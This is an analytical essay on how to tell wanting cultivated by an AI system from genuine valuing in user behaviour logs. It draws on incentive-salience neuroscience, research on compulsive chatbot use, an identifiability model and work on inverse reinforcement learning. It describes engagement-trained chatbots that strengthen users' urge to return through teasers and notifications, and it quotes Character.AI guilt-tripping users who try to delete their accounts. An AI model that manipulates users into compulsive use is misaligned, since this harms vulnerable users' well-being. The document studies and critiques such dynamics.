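# Telling AI-cultivated wanting from genuine valuing in user choice data

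## Wanting, liking and valuing in people who use AI systems

Many AI systems, from video feeds to chatbots, adjust what they show or say according to how people respond. A preference learner is any system that infers what people want or value from data about their behaviour. It makes an estimate from a log, a record of what users were shown and of their clicks, returns and ratings, and uses that estimate to choose what to show or say next. Its choices also influence the users. When users come back more and more often, they may have found something they have good reason to care about, or the system may have strengthened little more than their urge to come back.

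*Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), a psychiatric review, retells the case report of a 50-year-old man with a history of depression and no earlier addictions. He gave ChatGPT a female identity modelled on an idol he admired, and kept adding to her looks and personality through daily role-play. He eventually had five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. The treatment let him keep the chatbot but replaced the lovers with two sisterly figures and ruled out love as a theme. He gradually improved over the next ten days. His use was unusually heavy. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions in which 15% logged on daily and more than 90% kept their sessions under an hour.

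A log of this man's use would show long daily sessions and a growing cast of characters, but not the lost sleep. A system that treats returning as approval would classify him as an exceptionally satisfied customer. But his returns are equally consistent with great enjoyment, an urge that enjoyment no longer explained, or a considered view that the idol's company did him good.

To separate these possibilities, we distinguish wanting, liking and valuing. Wanting is a motivational pull towards something, which psychologists call incentive salience. Cues often trigger it, and it can grow without the person enjoying the thing more or approving of it more. Liking is the pleasure a person feels during an experience. As a working definition, valuing means caring about something in a way the person stands by on informed reflection. Philosophers disagree about what that takes, and we discuss their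 accounts later.

Wanting, liking and valuing can each occur without the others. A man at dinner hears his phone buzz, finds a discount code, puts the phone away and looks again four minutes later. He gets no pleasure from this and would gladly be rid of the urge, so he is only wanting. On the way home he enjoys a song that he would never look up and would not defend, so he only likes it. His sister, who is recovering from a knee operation, deeply values doing her exercises and would still value it however long she reflected, but she feels no pleasure in them and no urge to do them.

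Psychologists often put "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean incentive salience. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that ordinary wanting is a desire with a goal the person could state, whereas "wanting" is tied more to cues than to stated goals. For example, someone may want to finish a thesis in the ordinary sense but at times feel no pull to work on it. From here on, the word appears without quotation marks and always means incentive salience.

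### How a cue acquires pull, and keeps it

A notification sound means nothing to a new user. If a reply he enjoys follows it a few times, the pleasure triggers associative learning, which gives the sound incentive salience. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in “Liking” and “Wanting”* treats this as a normal and useful process that leads animals to food and mates. A cue with incentive salience catches people's attention and draws them towards it, sometimes when no reward is present. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, mention drug users who "chase ghosts", seeking out pebbles that resemble lumps of the drug. *The dark side of emotion* describes rats on stimulants that pressed a lever almost compulsively for just a cue that had once accompanied water.

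Bodily state then changes how strong the pull is at a given moment. *A multiple attribute model resolves a conflict between additive and multiplicative models* (Smith and Read, 2018) starts from the simplest model, in which the pull of a cue equals κ × r, where r is the reward that the cue predicts and κ is the strength of the relevant bodily need. If a smell of food has r = 2, its pull is 2 when κ is 1 and 6 when κ is 3.

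A change in bodily state can also reverse a cue's effect, as the "Dead Sea salt" experiments showed. Experimenters taught rats that one lever came with a squirt of disgustingly salty water and another with sugar water. The rats nibbled the sugar lever and kept away from the salt lever. On a later day, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the hormones of salt hunger, a state these rats had never been in. The salt lever now attracted them almost as much as the sugar lever. A related experiment looked at neurons in the ventral pallidum, a brain region whose firing tracks reward value. After salt depletion, these neurons responded to a salt cue at least as strongly as to a sugar cue from the first presentation, before the rats had tasted the salt again.

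A single product cannot yield that result, because r is negative for a repellent cue and stays negative when multiplied by any positive κ. Smith and Read therefore add up several products, one for each attribute of the thing on offer. In their illustrative numbers, the salt in very salty water contributes 1.0 times the current need for salt, and the danger of too much salt subtracts 2.0. At a salt need of 1, the total is −1.0 and the rat tends to stay away. At a salt need of 3, the total is +1.0 and the water attracts the rat, though less than a milder solution that scores 1.5.

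The timing matters most for inferring motives from behaviour. The rats' pursuit changed before they had any new experience of the reward, so it cannot have reflected a running average of past pleasures. A user who opens a companion app on lonely evenings and ignores it on busy ones might show something similar, but the model concerns bodily needs, and extending it to loneliness is an analogy.

Wanting can rise and fall with circumstances, but repeated exposure can also produce a lasting increase, called sensitization. In Robinson and Berridge's account of drugs, this happens in vulnerable individuals, and intermittent doses matter a great deal. Binges with pauses sensitize rats more than continuous access does. The brain's mesolimbic dopamine system, which runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens and related regions, comes to react more strongly to the drug and its cues. These stronger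 reactions occur in bursts when a cue appears, and the system can stay sensitized for months or years after the last dose. Because dopamine drives wanting but not liking in this account, wanting grows while pleasure stays level or even declines.

Two findings from the drug research matter for later sections. Surroundings can suppress wanting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. Uncertainty also strengthens wanting. Rats approach a cue that predicts food half the time more eagerly than one that predicts it every time, although the first cue is less reliable.

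### The experiments that separated wanting from liking

In the 1980s most researchers, including Robinson and Berridge, thought that dopamine produced pleasure. To test this, Berridge and his colleagues needed a measure of liking that did not depend on an animal's willingness to work for food, so they used facial expressions. Human infants lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, and apes, monkeys and rats make similar expressions. If dopamine produced the pleasure of sweetness, removing it should have eliminated the lip-licking.

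Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change these reactions. The researchers then injected a neurotoxin that destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the dorsal striatum. The rats never again ate, drank or pursued any reward of their own accord, but they showed the normal expressions of liking when an experimenter infused sugar solution into their mouths. These expressions still depended on how good the taste was, so they were more than a bare reflex. The same rats learned to gape at the sweet taste after training had made it aversive, and their liking reactions increased when they received a drug that enhances palatability without acting through dopamine.

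Raising dopamine produced the opposite pattern. When researchers stimulated the mesolimbic system, rats pursued and ate food more vigorously, but their facial liking reactions to it did not increase. In a later experiment, researchers stimulated the amygdala, which recruits the wanting circuitry, each time a rat met a metal rod that gave mildly painful shocks. An ordinary rat touches such a rod once or twice and then avoids it, but the stimulated rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly and climbed a barrier to reach it. Pairing the same stimulation with a reward also determined which reward the rats pursued. When it was paired with sugar, they pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and when it was paired with cocaine, the preference reversed.

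The rats with the rod are the clearest evidence that pursuit can occur without pleasure. But their situation was very different from that of a person using a phone, because an experimenter activated the circuit directly. Lip-licking is also a measure of pleasure from taste, and the pleasure of a good conversation has no such obvious outward sign.

### The human evidence and its critics

Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce people's reported desire for a reward but not their reported pleasure from it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, whose brains lack dopamine, rate sugar and chocolate milkshakes normally even when they are apathetic about getting them. Up to 45% of Parkinson's patients who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which in some cases become compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or internet use. Some patients crave far more of their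 dopamine medication than their doctors prescribe, but they do not like it more than other patients do. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed an alcohol use disorder reported that their wanting had grown while their liking "remained high and stable".

The human study most directly relevant to logs involved cocaine users who could press either of two buttons. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too low to produce any feeling or detectable change in the heart or circulation. The participants said that both buttons were worthless, and many insisted that they had tried the two equally, but the record of presses showed that they had chosen the cocaine. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as wanting without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. A preference learner given only the presses would have correctly predicted that these people would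 keep pressing, but it would have had no basis for inferring that they got any pleasure or benefit from it.

Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, and others weigh the evidence differently. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* accepts that wanting and liking can separate but treats this as abnormal, often the result of artificial interference with the dopamine system. On this view, wanting ordinarily depends on how rewarding the thing is. The objection has force here because most of the evidence above involves a neurotoxin, an electrode, an optical fibre or a drug, and a chatbot is none of these. If wanting normally follows reward, then a user's returns are normally fair evidence that he gets something from the visits, and anyone who says otherwise about a particular product needs to justify the claim.

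Other critics accept that addicted people feel strong urges but dispute the cause. George Koob and colleagues hold that people keep taking drugs mainly to escape the distress of being without them. Robinson and Berridge answer that many relapses happen without distress, long after withdrawal has ended. Habit theorists suppose that drug taking becomes automatic. The reply is that people who must find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a price each day are improvising. Researchers also disagree about whether the dopamine system is overactive or depleted in addiction. Some brain scans show fewer dopamine receptors in addicted people, which Robinson and Berridge suggest may result from heavy use.

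The evidence that wanting and liking are separable is stronger than the evidence that sensitization is the main explanation for addiction. Interventions in rats and drug studies in people both support the separation, but researchers still dispute how much of addiction sensitization explains. The dispute also matters in practice, since someone who returns to a chatbot because its absence makes him anxious may show the same pattern of visits as someone who returns in response to a notification, and they would need different help.

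### The loop

A system that learns from engagement can strengthen the wanting that it then measures. Suppose a chatbot can end a conversation plainly or with a hint of something to come tomorrow, and users find both endings equally pleasant to read. In this invented example, 300 of every 1,000 users return the next day after the plain ending and 330 after the teaser. The operator trains the system on next-day returns, which shifts it towards the teaser. Users now see the teaser every evening and associate it more strongly with the next day's reply, and after a month 400 in 1,000 return. The new data favour the teaser more strongly than the old data did, partly because of the system's own effect on users, and training on them shifts the system further towards the teaser.

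The 70 extra returns in this example come from cultivated wanting, which is wanting that the AI system itself produced or strengthened in its users. This can happen even if no one at the company intended to make users compulsive, because the loop requires only a measure that wanting can raise and a procedure that does more of whatever raised that measure.

It is harder to say how far real chatbots run this loop. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* identifies personalisation and instant replies as features that reinforce use. It also points to training on human feedback, in which people's choices among responses steer the model. Vasiliu reports a similar proposal about four design features: replies that vary unpredictably, replies that appear immediately, notifications, and an agreeable, empathetic tone. Each has a counterpart in the laboratory. An unpredictable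 reply resembles the cue that is followed by a reward half the time, and a notification resembles any cue that precedes a reward. These are arguments from design. The features could increase users' wanting, but showing that they did would require measuring it before and after.

Researchers have already tried to infer wanting from large logs of video game play. Bonometti, Ruiz and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating the Manifold Structure of Attributed Incentive Salience*, trained a neural network on records from more than three million players to predict how long and how intensely each would play in future. They interpreted the network's internal representation of each player as an approximation of incentive salience, and left liking aside because it is difficult to measure outside the laboratory. The network predicted future play better than rival methods, but the interpretation of its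 representation as incentive salience came from theory. A representation that predicts future play would also reflect a player's settled and well-founded love of the game, and the prediction task does not distinguish this from incentive salience.

### What is known about compulsive chatbot use

Some people say they cannot stop using chatbots. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries from 14 forums in which users described addictive use. These users reported relapses, conflict with the rest of their lives and other complaints that match the usual components of behavioural addiction. Shen and colleagues sort the cases into three types: escapist role-play, companionship with a pseudo-social partner, and "epistemic rabbit holes", or endless rounds of question and answer. All three involve the "AI Genie"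 of the title, users' ability to get exactly what they want with almost no effort. The paper opens with a message from Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, warning people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared".

The study shows that such experiences exist and what they are like, but it cannot show how common they are. The researchers searched for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so the sample consists of people who already saw themselves in those terms. It would exclude users who felt the same pull but didn't complain, as well as heavy users who were content.

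Where surveys do give rates, the figures deserve little confidence. Vasiliu cites a Chinese study of adolescents in which 17% met the criterion for AI dependence at first and 24% a semester later, and a study of 248 students in Zimbabwe that found addictive patterns in 33%. The two studies used different questionnaires with different thresholds. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) examines 37 studies of problematic AI use, nearly all of them surveys and most of them conducted at a single point in time. Many of the scales borrow their criteria from research on gambling, gaming or smartphones (one study took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction). These scales are built on the assumption that heavy AI use has the structure of an addiction, so they cannot test whether it does. One questionnaire counts agreement with "I always prefer to use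 ChatGPT to find information" towards dependence. A person who has sensibly concluded that the tool works well would agree with that statement, which would raise her dependence score.

Neither the DSM-5-TR nor the ICD-11, psychiatry's main diagnostic manuals, recognises a disorder of chatbot use, though both cover gambling and gaming. Some psychologists reject the idea of chatbot addiction as a moral panic without convincing evidence of impairment. Studies repeatedly find that depression, loneliness and social anxiety go together with compulsive use. In the Chinese study, emotional problems came before dependence, but dependence did not predict later problems. The link was mediated by using AI for escape or company, but not by using it for fun or to get things done.

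The amount of use alone is a poor guide to users' well-being. ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* describes a study of companion-chatbot users that found no inherent connection between intensive use and poorer well-being, which depended instead on users' motives and circumstances. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports on a two-year study of people who used Replika, a companion chatbot. These users found support in it, but their online posts showed more signs of distress over the same period. This could be because the chatbot harmed them or because people in growing distress sought it out. Distinguishing between these explanations takes experiments, such as the trial of relationship-seeking AI described later.

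The idea of sensitization is extended to chatbots by analogy, first from drugs to compulsive behaviours and then from those behaviours to chatbot use. Robinson and Berridge proposed their theory for drugs. In the past decade, brain scans have shown that some compulsive gamblers, binge eaters and people in treatment for compulsive pornography use react to cues for their behaviour much as drug users do to drug cues. Robinson and Berridge now believe that sensitization can develop in such people without any drug. The scans mostly compare affected people with unaffected ones, so they don't establish whether the behaviour caused the stronger reaction or the reaction came first. Even this kind of comparison seems to be missing for chatbot users.

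No published study appears to have shown neural sensitization from the use of an AI system. To show it, researchers would have to record the same people's brain responses to a chatbot's cues over time and find that the responses grew with exposure and stayed stronger after a period of abstinence, without a matching growth in pleasure. Existing brain research on AI use has examined other questions. PsyPost's *Brain scans shed light on why women develop romantic feelings* describes an experiment on romantic feeling in the moment, which recorded the brain activity of 42 women as they responded to attractive virtual characters. An EEG study at MIT, also among the works Vasiliu reviews, concerned mental effort and found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with ChatGPT.

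Research on related technologies offers closer but still incomplete evidence. Giving and receiving "likes" on a simulated social media feed activates the ventral striatum, according to *Beyond problematic social media use and the brain*, but any working reward system responds to rewards, so this activation doesn't show sensitization. *Do People Dream of Sex with Androids?*, which surveys the neuroscience of sex mediated by technology, calls the involvement of reward circuits "a plausible hypothesis rather than an established finding". Vasiliu likewise says that reward processing in heavy chatbot users still needs investigation.

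The lack of brain evidence limits what anyone can claim about mechanism. But cultivated wanting is defined by how strongly a person is drawn to something and what caused that pull, not by dopamine activity. If months of using a chatbot make a man return to it more often, but he enjoys the conversations no more than before and would not, on reflection, endorse the extra hours, then the chatbot has cultivated wanting in him.

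## Two explanations that predict the same log

Anyone judging whether a chatbot has cultivated wanting in its users often has only the log. Suppose use and ratings have both risen over several months. The users may have come to value the chatbot more, or the chatbot may have strengthened their wanting and made them rate it more generously while doing no more for them than at first. If each possible log has the same probability under both explanations, they are observationally equivalent, and more log data will never favour one over the other.

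Economists have studied problems of this kind since at least 1915, when, according to Lewbel's *The Identification Zoo* (2018), Philip Wright recognised the textbook case. Data on pig iron seemed to show a demand curve that sloped upwards, as if buyers bought more iron when it cost more. Wright pointed out that it was really a supply curve, because demand had kept shifting and each shift had added another point along it. More data of the same sort would have made the curve more precise without showing whether it was supply or demand.

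Under Lewbel's definition, a quantity is identifiable if only one value of it is consistent with the model's assumptions and everything that unlimited data of a given kind could reveal. An analyst has to check this before choosing a statistical method, because no method can converge on the value of a quantity that the data do not determine.

### What returns and ratings depend on

The following model is an illustration, kept as simple as the problem allows, and nobody has fitted it to a real product. Let h stand for a user's exposure history. Three quantities may change with h:

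- v(h) is value: how much better or worse a session is for the user than whatever else she would have done with the time, by standards she would stand by on informed reflection.
- w(h) is wanting: the pull towards a session over and above its value.
- m(h) is rating distortion: whatever makes her rating differ from the value, such as politeness, a passing mood or reluctance to give a friendly companion two stars.

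Clicks and returns depend on value and wanting together. Ratings depend on value and distortion together:

chance of a session = F(v(h) + w(h))

average rating in stars = 3 + v(h) + m(h)

F can be any function that rises with its input. The usual choice is the logistic function, F(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which gives 50% when x is zero. Each extra unit of x multiplies the odds of a session by about 2.7. Zero stands for the outside option, the user's next-best use of her time. The model needs a reference point like this because choices between options can reveal only differences in utility, as *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* (2022) points out.

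### Moving value into wanting

Now take any function g(h) of the exposure history. Add it to v, and subtract it from both w and m. The sums that govern behaviour stay the same:

(v + g) + (w − g) = v + w

(v + g) + (m − g) = v + m

At every history, then, the user is exactly as likely as before to return and to give any particular rating. The system's behaviour doesn't change either, because it chooses what to show from the log so far and has no other access to v, w or m. A complete log is a sequence of steps in which the system shows something, the user responds and perhaps the user rates it. The probability of the log is the product of the probabilities of these steps, so it is also unchanged.

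The argument holds for a log of any length, with any number of users, so v is not identifiable. The choice of g is also free. It can be zero for new users and grow with exposure, or apply to one kind of content and not another. Lewbel calls a quantity set identified when the data rule out at least some of its possible values. Here v is not even set identified, because some combination of w and m will reconcile any proposed value function with the log.

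The log does determine other quantities. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in *identification*, an entry in an economics dictionary, call a function of the unknowns identifiable when all observationally equivalent explanations agree on it. The total v + w is identifiable, which is why a preference learner can predict returns very well without any information about their value. The difference w − m, the amount by which pursuit exceeds the person's verdict, is also identifiable, because subtracting g from both w and m doesn't change it.

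The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless had a large w − m. Robinson and Berridge attribute the gap to wanting. In this model, though, the same presses and verdicts could come from people who got some benefit from the drug but didn't report it, which would make m negative. Robinson and Berridge can reply that the dose was too low for any bodily effect to be felt or measured. This is a good reply, but it relies on measurements that a record of presses and verdicts would not contain.

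The result still holds if wanting is the strength of a cue times the strength of a need, because the argument places no condition on how w arises. It also holds if wanting multiplies value instead of adding to it and distortion does the same to ratings, since an analyst could double v and halve w and m without changing any prediction. This second version has a psychological defect, however, because a positive multiplier could never make a painful thing attractive, and the rats that kept returning to the rod that shocked them suggest that wanting can.

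### An example in which the best policy reverses

Suppose a chatbot messages each user every evening, and let E be the number of months a user has been receiving these messages. In the log, the probability that a user starts a session on a given evening is the logistic function of −1 + 0.5E, so it rises from 27% for a new user to 73% after four months. The average rating rises from two stars to four over the same period.

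In the value explanation, v grows by half a unit a month while w and m stay at zero. Perhaps the chatbot has learned what the user likes to talk about, or she has learned how to get good answers from it. In the wanting explanation, v stays at −1. The user has come to want the evening message more, and she has become more generous in her ratings at the same rate. The function g that turns the value explanation into the wanting explanation is −0.5E.

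| Months of messages (E) | Chance of a session | Average rating | v, w, m if value grew | v, w, m if wanting grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 2 stars | −1, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 3 stars | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 1, 1 |
| 4 | 73% | 4 stars | +1, 0, 0 | −1, 2, 2 |

After four months, a session is worth +1 relative to the outside option if value grew and −1 if wanting grew. Suppose the operator must decide whether to keep the service open to these users. If it stays open, they will have about 731 sessions over 1,000 user-evenings, for a total of +731 units if value grew and −731 if wanting grew. Closing it produces zero either way, so the operator should keep it open only if value grew. A system trained to raise returns or ratings would keep it open in both cases.

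This calculation treats variation between evenings as noise, but the variation may reflect real circumstances, such as a cancelled dinner that makes a chat more worthwhile than usual. Users would then tend to have sessions on the evenings when they benefit most, and their average gain per evening would be ln(1 + e^(v+w)) − w × (chance of a session). For a new user, that is 0.31 units in both explanations. After four months, it is 1.31 if value grew and −0.15 if wanting grew. The loss is smaller than in the simple calculation, but the best policy still reverses between the two explanations. In the wanting explanation, the operator would do best to offer new users the chatbot without the evening messages. That would hold E at zero and keep the gain at 0.31.

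### A model of video-game players

*From Theory to Behaviour* (Bonometti, Ringer and colleagues, 2020), a forerunner of the video-game study by Bonometti and colleagues in the previous section, shows how easily researchers can give the total v + w the name of one of its parts. It used records of 3.24 million players of six games from Square Enix, a publisher that also employed two of the researchers. Its theory is that a rewarding session makes a game more salient to the player, and that this salience governs how much she plays afterwards. The records contain no measure of reward or salience, so the researchers assumed they could infer how rewarding a session was from the player's history of play, after allowing for outside influences such as school holidays.

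They trained a recurrent neural network, which updates a running summary of a player's history after each session. Its inputs included the session's length, the time since the previous session, the number of different actions the player took, the time, the date and the player's broad region. It predicted whether the player would quit, how many more minutes and sessions she would play, and how long she would stay away. On all four predictions, it outperformed two simpler models that used only the latest session.

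As in the later study, the researchers interpreted what the network had learned about each player, here its running summary, as an approximation of incentive salience. They used "salience" and "engagement" interchangeably, arguing that the two "do not differ from a behavioural point of view". In the notation above, the summary approximates v + w. When they grouped players by this summary, the groups with the highest predicted engagement had a history of long and frequent sessions, as incentive-salience theory implies. But the predictions would have been the same if the researchers had called the summary "appreciation".

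This doesn't matter to a publisher that only wants to know who will be playing next month, but it does matter when someone uses the summary to decide whether players should be playing less. Bonometti and colleagues say their approach cannot reveal which features of the player, the game or the surroundings cause changes in engagement.

### Parallels in economics

Research on brand loyalty contains an exact equivalence of the same kind. In a habit model, a shopper gets extra utility from buying the brand she bought last time. In a switching-cost model, she loses utility when she changes brands. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products* treats the two as equivalent when the cost of switching to a given brand doesn't depend on which brand the shopper is leaving. A bonus of 0.5 for staying gives staying the same advantage over switching as a penalty of 0.5 for leaving. Purchases reveal only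 that advantage, so they can't show whether the shopper gets something out of her loyalty or is only avoiding the nuisance of switching.

Engagement and benefit can also move separately within a single model. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, works out what happens when the system corrects a recommendation. Some viewers would have watched something anyway and now watch a title that suits them better, so their true utility rises while engagement stays the same. Others would have watched nothing, but the new recommendation draws them in, and engagement rises while their true utility falls. The model doesn't show how many real viewers belong to each group.

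Most econometric work on repeated choice addresses the earlier question of whether past use raises present use at all. In the chatbot example, exposure raises use by construction, but in a real log, the users with four months of exposure might simply have been keen from the start. *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (2026) describes this as the central difficulty in estimating how persistent choices are, because persistence may come from the influence of past choices or from lasting differences in taste that the researcher cannot see. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) adds that the same persistence can come from tastes that change over time, or from moods or circumstances that carry over from one period to the next. It describes a test that can reject fixed tastes as the full explanation by checking whether the order of a person's choices matters when circumstances stay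 the same. But a rejection doesn't show which of the other causes is at work.

Solving this problem would be valuable, and it would establish that exposure raised use. But the value and wanting explanations both predict that, so the result would not separate wanting from value.

The closest published parallel to the reversal of policy comes from research on smoking. Gruber and Köszegi compared two models of addiction in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001). In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's "rational addiction" model, smokers foresee that today's cigarette will strengthen tomorrow's craving and lower their future well-being, and they smoke when the benefits outweigh those harms. Gruber and Köszegi built a rival model in which smokers also look ahead but, at every moment, give extra weight to the present. These smokers keep smoking more than their own long-run preferences favour.

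To test whether smokers look ahead, Gruber and Köszegi studied cigarette tax increases that US states had enacted but not yet put into effect. Monthly birth records, which included how much each mother smoked, showed that smoking fell before the increases took effect. Cigarette sales rose in the same period, presumably because people were stocking up. The fall in smoking rules out models in which smokers ignore the future, but it fits both of the models they were comparing, and they could not tell the two apart in their data.

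The two models had very different implications for policy. If addiction is rational, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm that smokers do to others. If smokers are inconsistent over time, the tax should also reflect the harm they do to themselves, which the researchers put at about $30 a pack in lost life expectancy. They estimated that even modest inconsistency would raise the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. The models match less closely than v and w do, because they made similar predictions about the available data, not identical predictions about all possible data. The higher tax also depends on the researchers' decision to judge smokers' welfare by their long-run preferences, which they could not have settled with any record of smoking.

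### Assumptions that would break the tie

The log can't separate value from wanting because g can be any function. An assumption separates them completely if it forces g to be zero. Any one of three assumptions would do this if it were true and the log contained the right observations.

**Ratings contain no distortion.** If m is zero at every history, subtracting a nonzero g would violate the assumption, so g must be zero. The analyst can then read value directly from the ratings. In the example, a four-star average means that v is +1, and the wanting explanation fails because it requires m to be 2. Assuming only that the distortion is constant, but of unknown size, would not be enough. The analyst would know that value grew by two units, but it could have grown from −1 to +1 or from −3 to −1, and the operator's decision depends on whether the final value is above zero.

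**Wanting fades after withdrawal, and value does not.** Suppose a month away from the chatbot reduces w to zero and leaves v unchanged. When a user with four months of exposure returns from such a break, her chance of a session on the first evening is F(v), which is 73% if value grew and 27% if wanting grew. Both parts of the assumption are necessary. If she also valued the chatbot less after a month away, as someone might lose interest in a language she had stopped practising, a drop in use would fit either explanation. If her wanting had not faded by then, steady use would also fit either explanation. In the drug research, sensitization could last for months or years after the last dose.

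**Only wanting needs a cue.** Suppose w acts only on evenings when the message arrives, while v acts every evening. If the operator sometimes skips the message, the chance of a session on those evenings again depends on v alone, and the two explanations again predict different chances, 73% and 27%.

This assumption has some support from the psychology of incentive salience, since Smith and Read model a response as happening only when a cue elicits it. But they also allow for internal cues. A person's mind may wander to something and, if a need is also present, prompt them to seek it out. An evening without a message may therefore still include a cue. People may also need reminders to do things they value. The woman recovering from a knee operation valued her exercises but felt no urge to do them, so a nightly message might well double the number she did, and an analyst would be wrong to attribute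 the whole difference to wanting.

The log must also contain evenings to which these assumptions apply. The assumption about fading applies only if some users take a month off, and the assumption about cues applies only if the operator sometimes skips a message.

### What the tie does not imply

The result that v cannot be identified applies to a model that leaves w and m unrestricted. It does not apply to someone who has good evidence for one of the assumptions above and so uses a restricted model. The right response in that case is to examine the evidence.

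Two explanations can predict the same log without being equally probable. By Bayes' rule, the odds on an explanation after seeing the log equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by the ratio of the log's probability under that explanation to its probability under the rival. For observationally equivalent explanations, this ratio is exactly one. Someone who gave the value explanation odds of four to one before opening the log should still give it four to one afterwards, however many sessions the log records.

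The starting odds can rest on good evidence from outside the log. For instance, if the critics of Robinson and Berridge are right that wanting ordinarily follows reward, the value explanation deserves higher starting odds. An analyst who learns that the operator chose the wording of the evening messages solely because it raised next-day returns has reason to lower those odds, however many users the log covers.

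## Why more behaviour and simpler explanations do not settle it

One natural reply to this deadlock is that the log is too narrow, and that an analyst who also saw how the user spends her holidays, or what she does after deleting the app, would know what she values. A second is to prefer the simpler explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the same data.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that both replies fail unless the analyst also assumes something about how a person's values lead to her behaviour. Their argument is mathematical and comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with inferring people's goals from their actions.

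### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann consider the best possible case for the first reply, where the analyst already knows the person's policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. A situation can include her whole history, and giving a rating is an action like any other, so the policy covers everything a log could contain.

The analyst has to split this policy into two parts. The reward, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the person cares about it. The planner, p, is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including the person's foresight, mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. Here, the reward represents valuing, and wanting belongs to the planner because it can draw people towards things they do not value.

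Every reward is compatible with every policy, because a planner could output that policy whatever reward it receives. Suppose a user opens a companion app when a message arrives and leaves it closed otherwise. She may value the conversations and act on that value, or she may place no value on them and simply respond to the notification. She may even care only about stamp collecting and have a planner that produces the same behaviour regardless. Nothing she does can rule out even this last explanation, although it is absurd.

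Bayesian statistics doesn't avoid the problem. To weigh one reward against another, the analyst needs the probability of the policy under each reward, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The likelihood of a reward is undefined until someone supplies P(p), the prior probability of each planner. Treating all planners as equally likely makes the evidence worthless, even though it sounds neutral. With two situations (message or no message) and two actions (open or don't open), there are four possible policies. For any reward on a finite list of candidates, exactly a quarter of all planners produce the policy that the analyst observed. Every reward therefore has the same likelihood, 1/4, and the observation doesn't change the analyst's odds.

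A system that acts on the wrong reward can do a lot of harm. Its regret is how far its result falls short of the best it could have achieved, measured by the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the system does, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible under any policy and any reward. The person's behaviour rules out no reward, so this one could be the person's true reward.

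Suppose an operator must either keep a chatbot open to a user or close it, and each outcome has a true value between −1 and 1. An operator who commits to either choice risks a regret of 2, the largest possible, because that choice could be worth −1 and the alternative +1. Tossing a coin halves the worst expected regret to 1, and no other rule does better. The theorem covers only the worst case, not how likely it is.

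### The simplest pairs are absurd

Impossibility results of this kind often disappear once the analyst assumes that simple explanations are more probable. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates an object. They then show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest compatible with any policy:

- (p_π, 0): the person values nothing, and the planner outputs her actual behaviour whatever the reward. This is behaviour without any valuing.
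- (p_g, R_π): the reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and a greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Everything she does is exactly what she values.
- (−p_g, −R_π): the reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, and the planner picks the lowest. She always does what she values least.

A program that contains any compatible pair can generate the policy with one more short instruction, "apply p to R", so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each absurd pair consists of the policy and a few short instructions, so its complexity is close to that minimum. The planner in a realistic pair would also have to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, in one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for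 goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

As an invented example, suppose the policy takes 1,000 bits to describe, an absurd pair 1,020 and the realistic pair 1,400. A simplicity prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would favour the absurd pair by 2^380 to one. Both pairs predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so no observation of it could change those odds. The pair (p_g, R_π) is less far-fetched than it looks, since an operator who treats every return as approval has in effect adopted it.

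Even a realistic pair of planner p and reward R has an opposite that is about equally simple. The planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its negative, so (−p)(−R) = p(R), and (−p, −R) fits the behaviour whenever (p, R) does. For example, if a woman's evening chats can be explained by her valuing them and usually acting on her values, they can also be explained by her disvaluing them just as much and usually acting against her values.

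The value and wanting explanations of the evening messages are much less extreme than this. In the value explanation, only one quantity changes over time. The wanting explanation has two if wanting and rating distortion change separately, but only one if the messages create an attachment that raises both returns and ratings, so the value explanation is not necessarily simpler. Even if one explanation were three bits shorter, that would only give it starting odds of eight to one, and the log could not change those odds.

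### Limits of the result

The proof that any reward fits the behaviour relies on allowing any planner, including ones that ignore what the person values. Someone who believes that people usually get something out of what they repeatedly choose has already rejected most of these planners. The theorem doesn't refute that belief, but it does show that the belief, or something like it, has to come from outside the record of behaviour.

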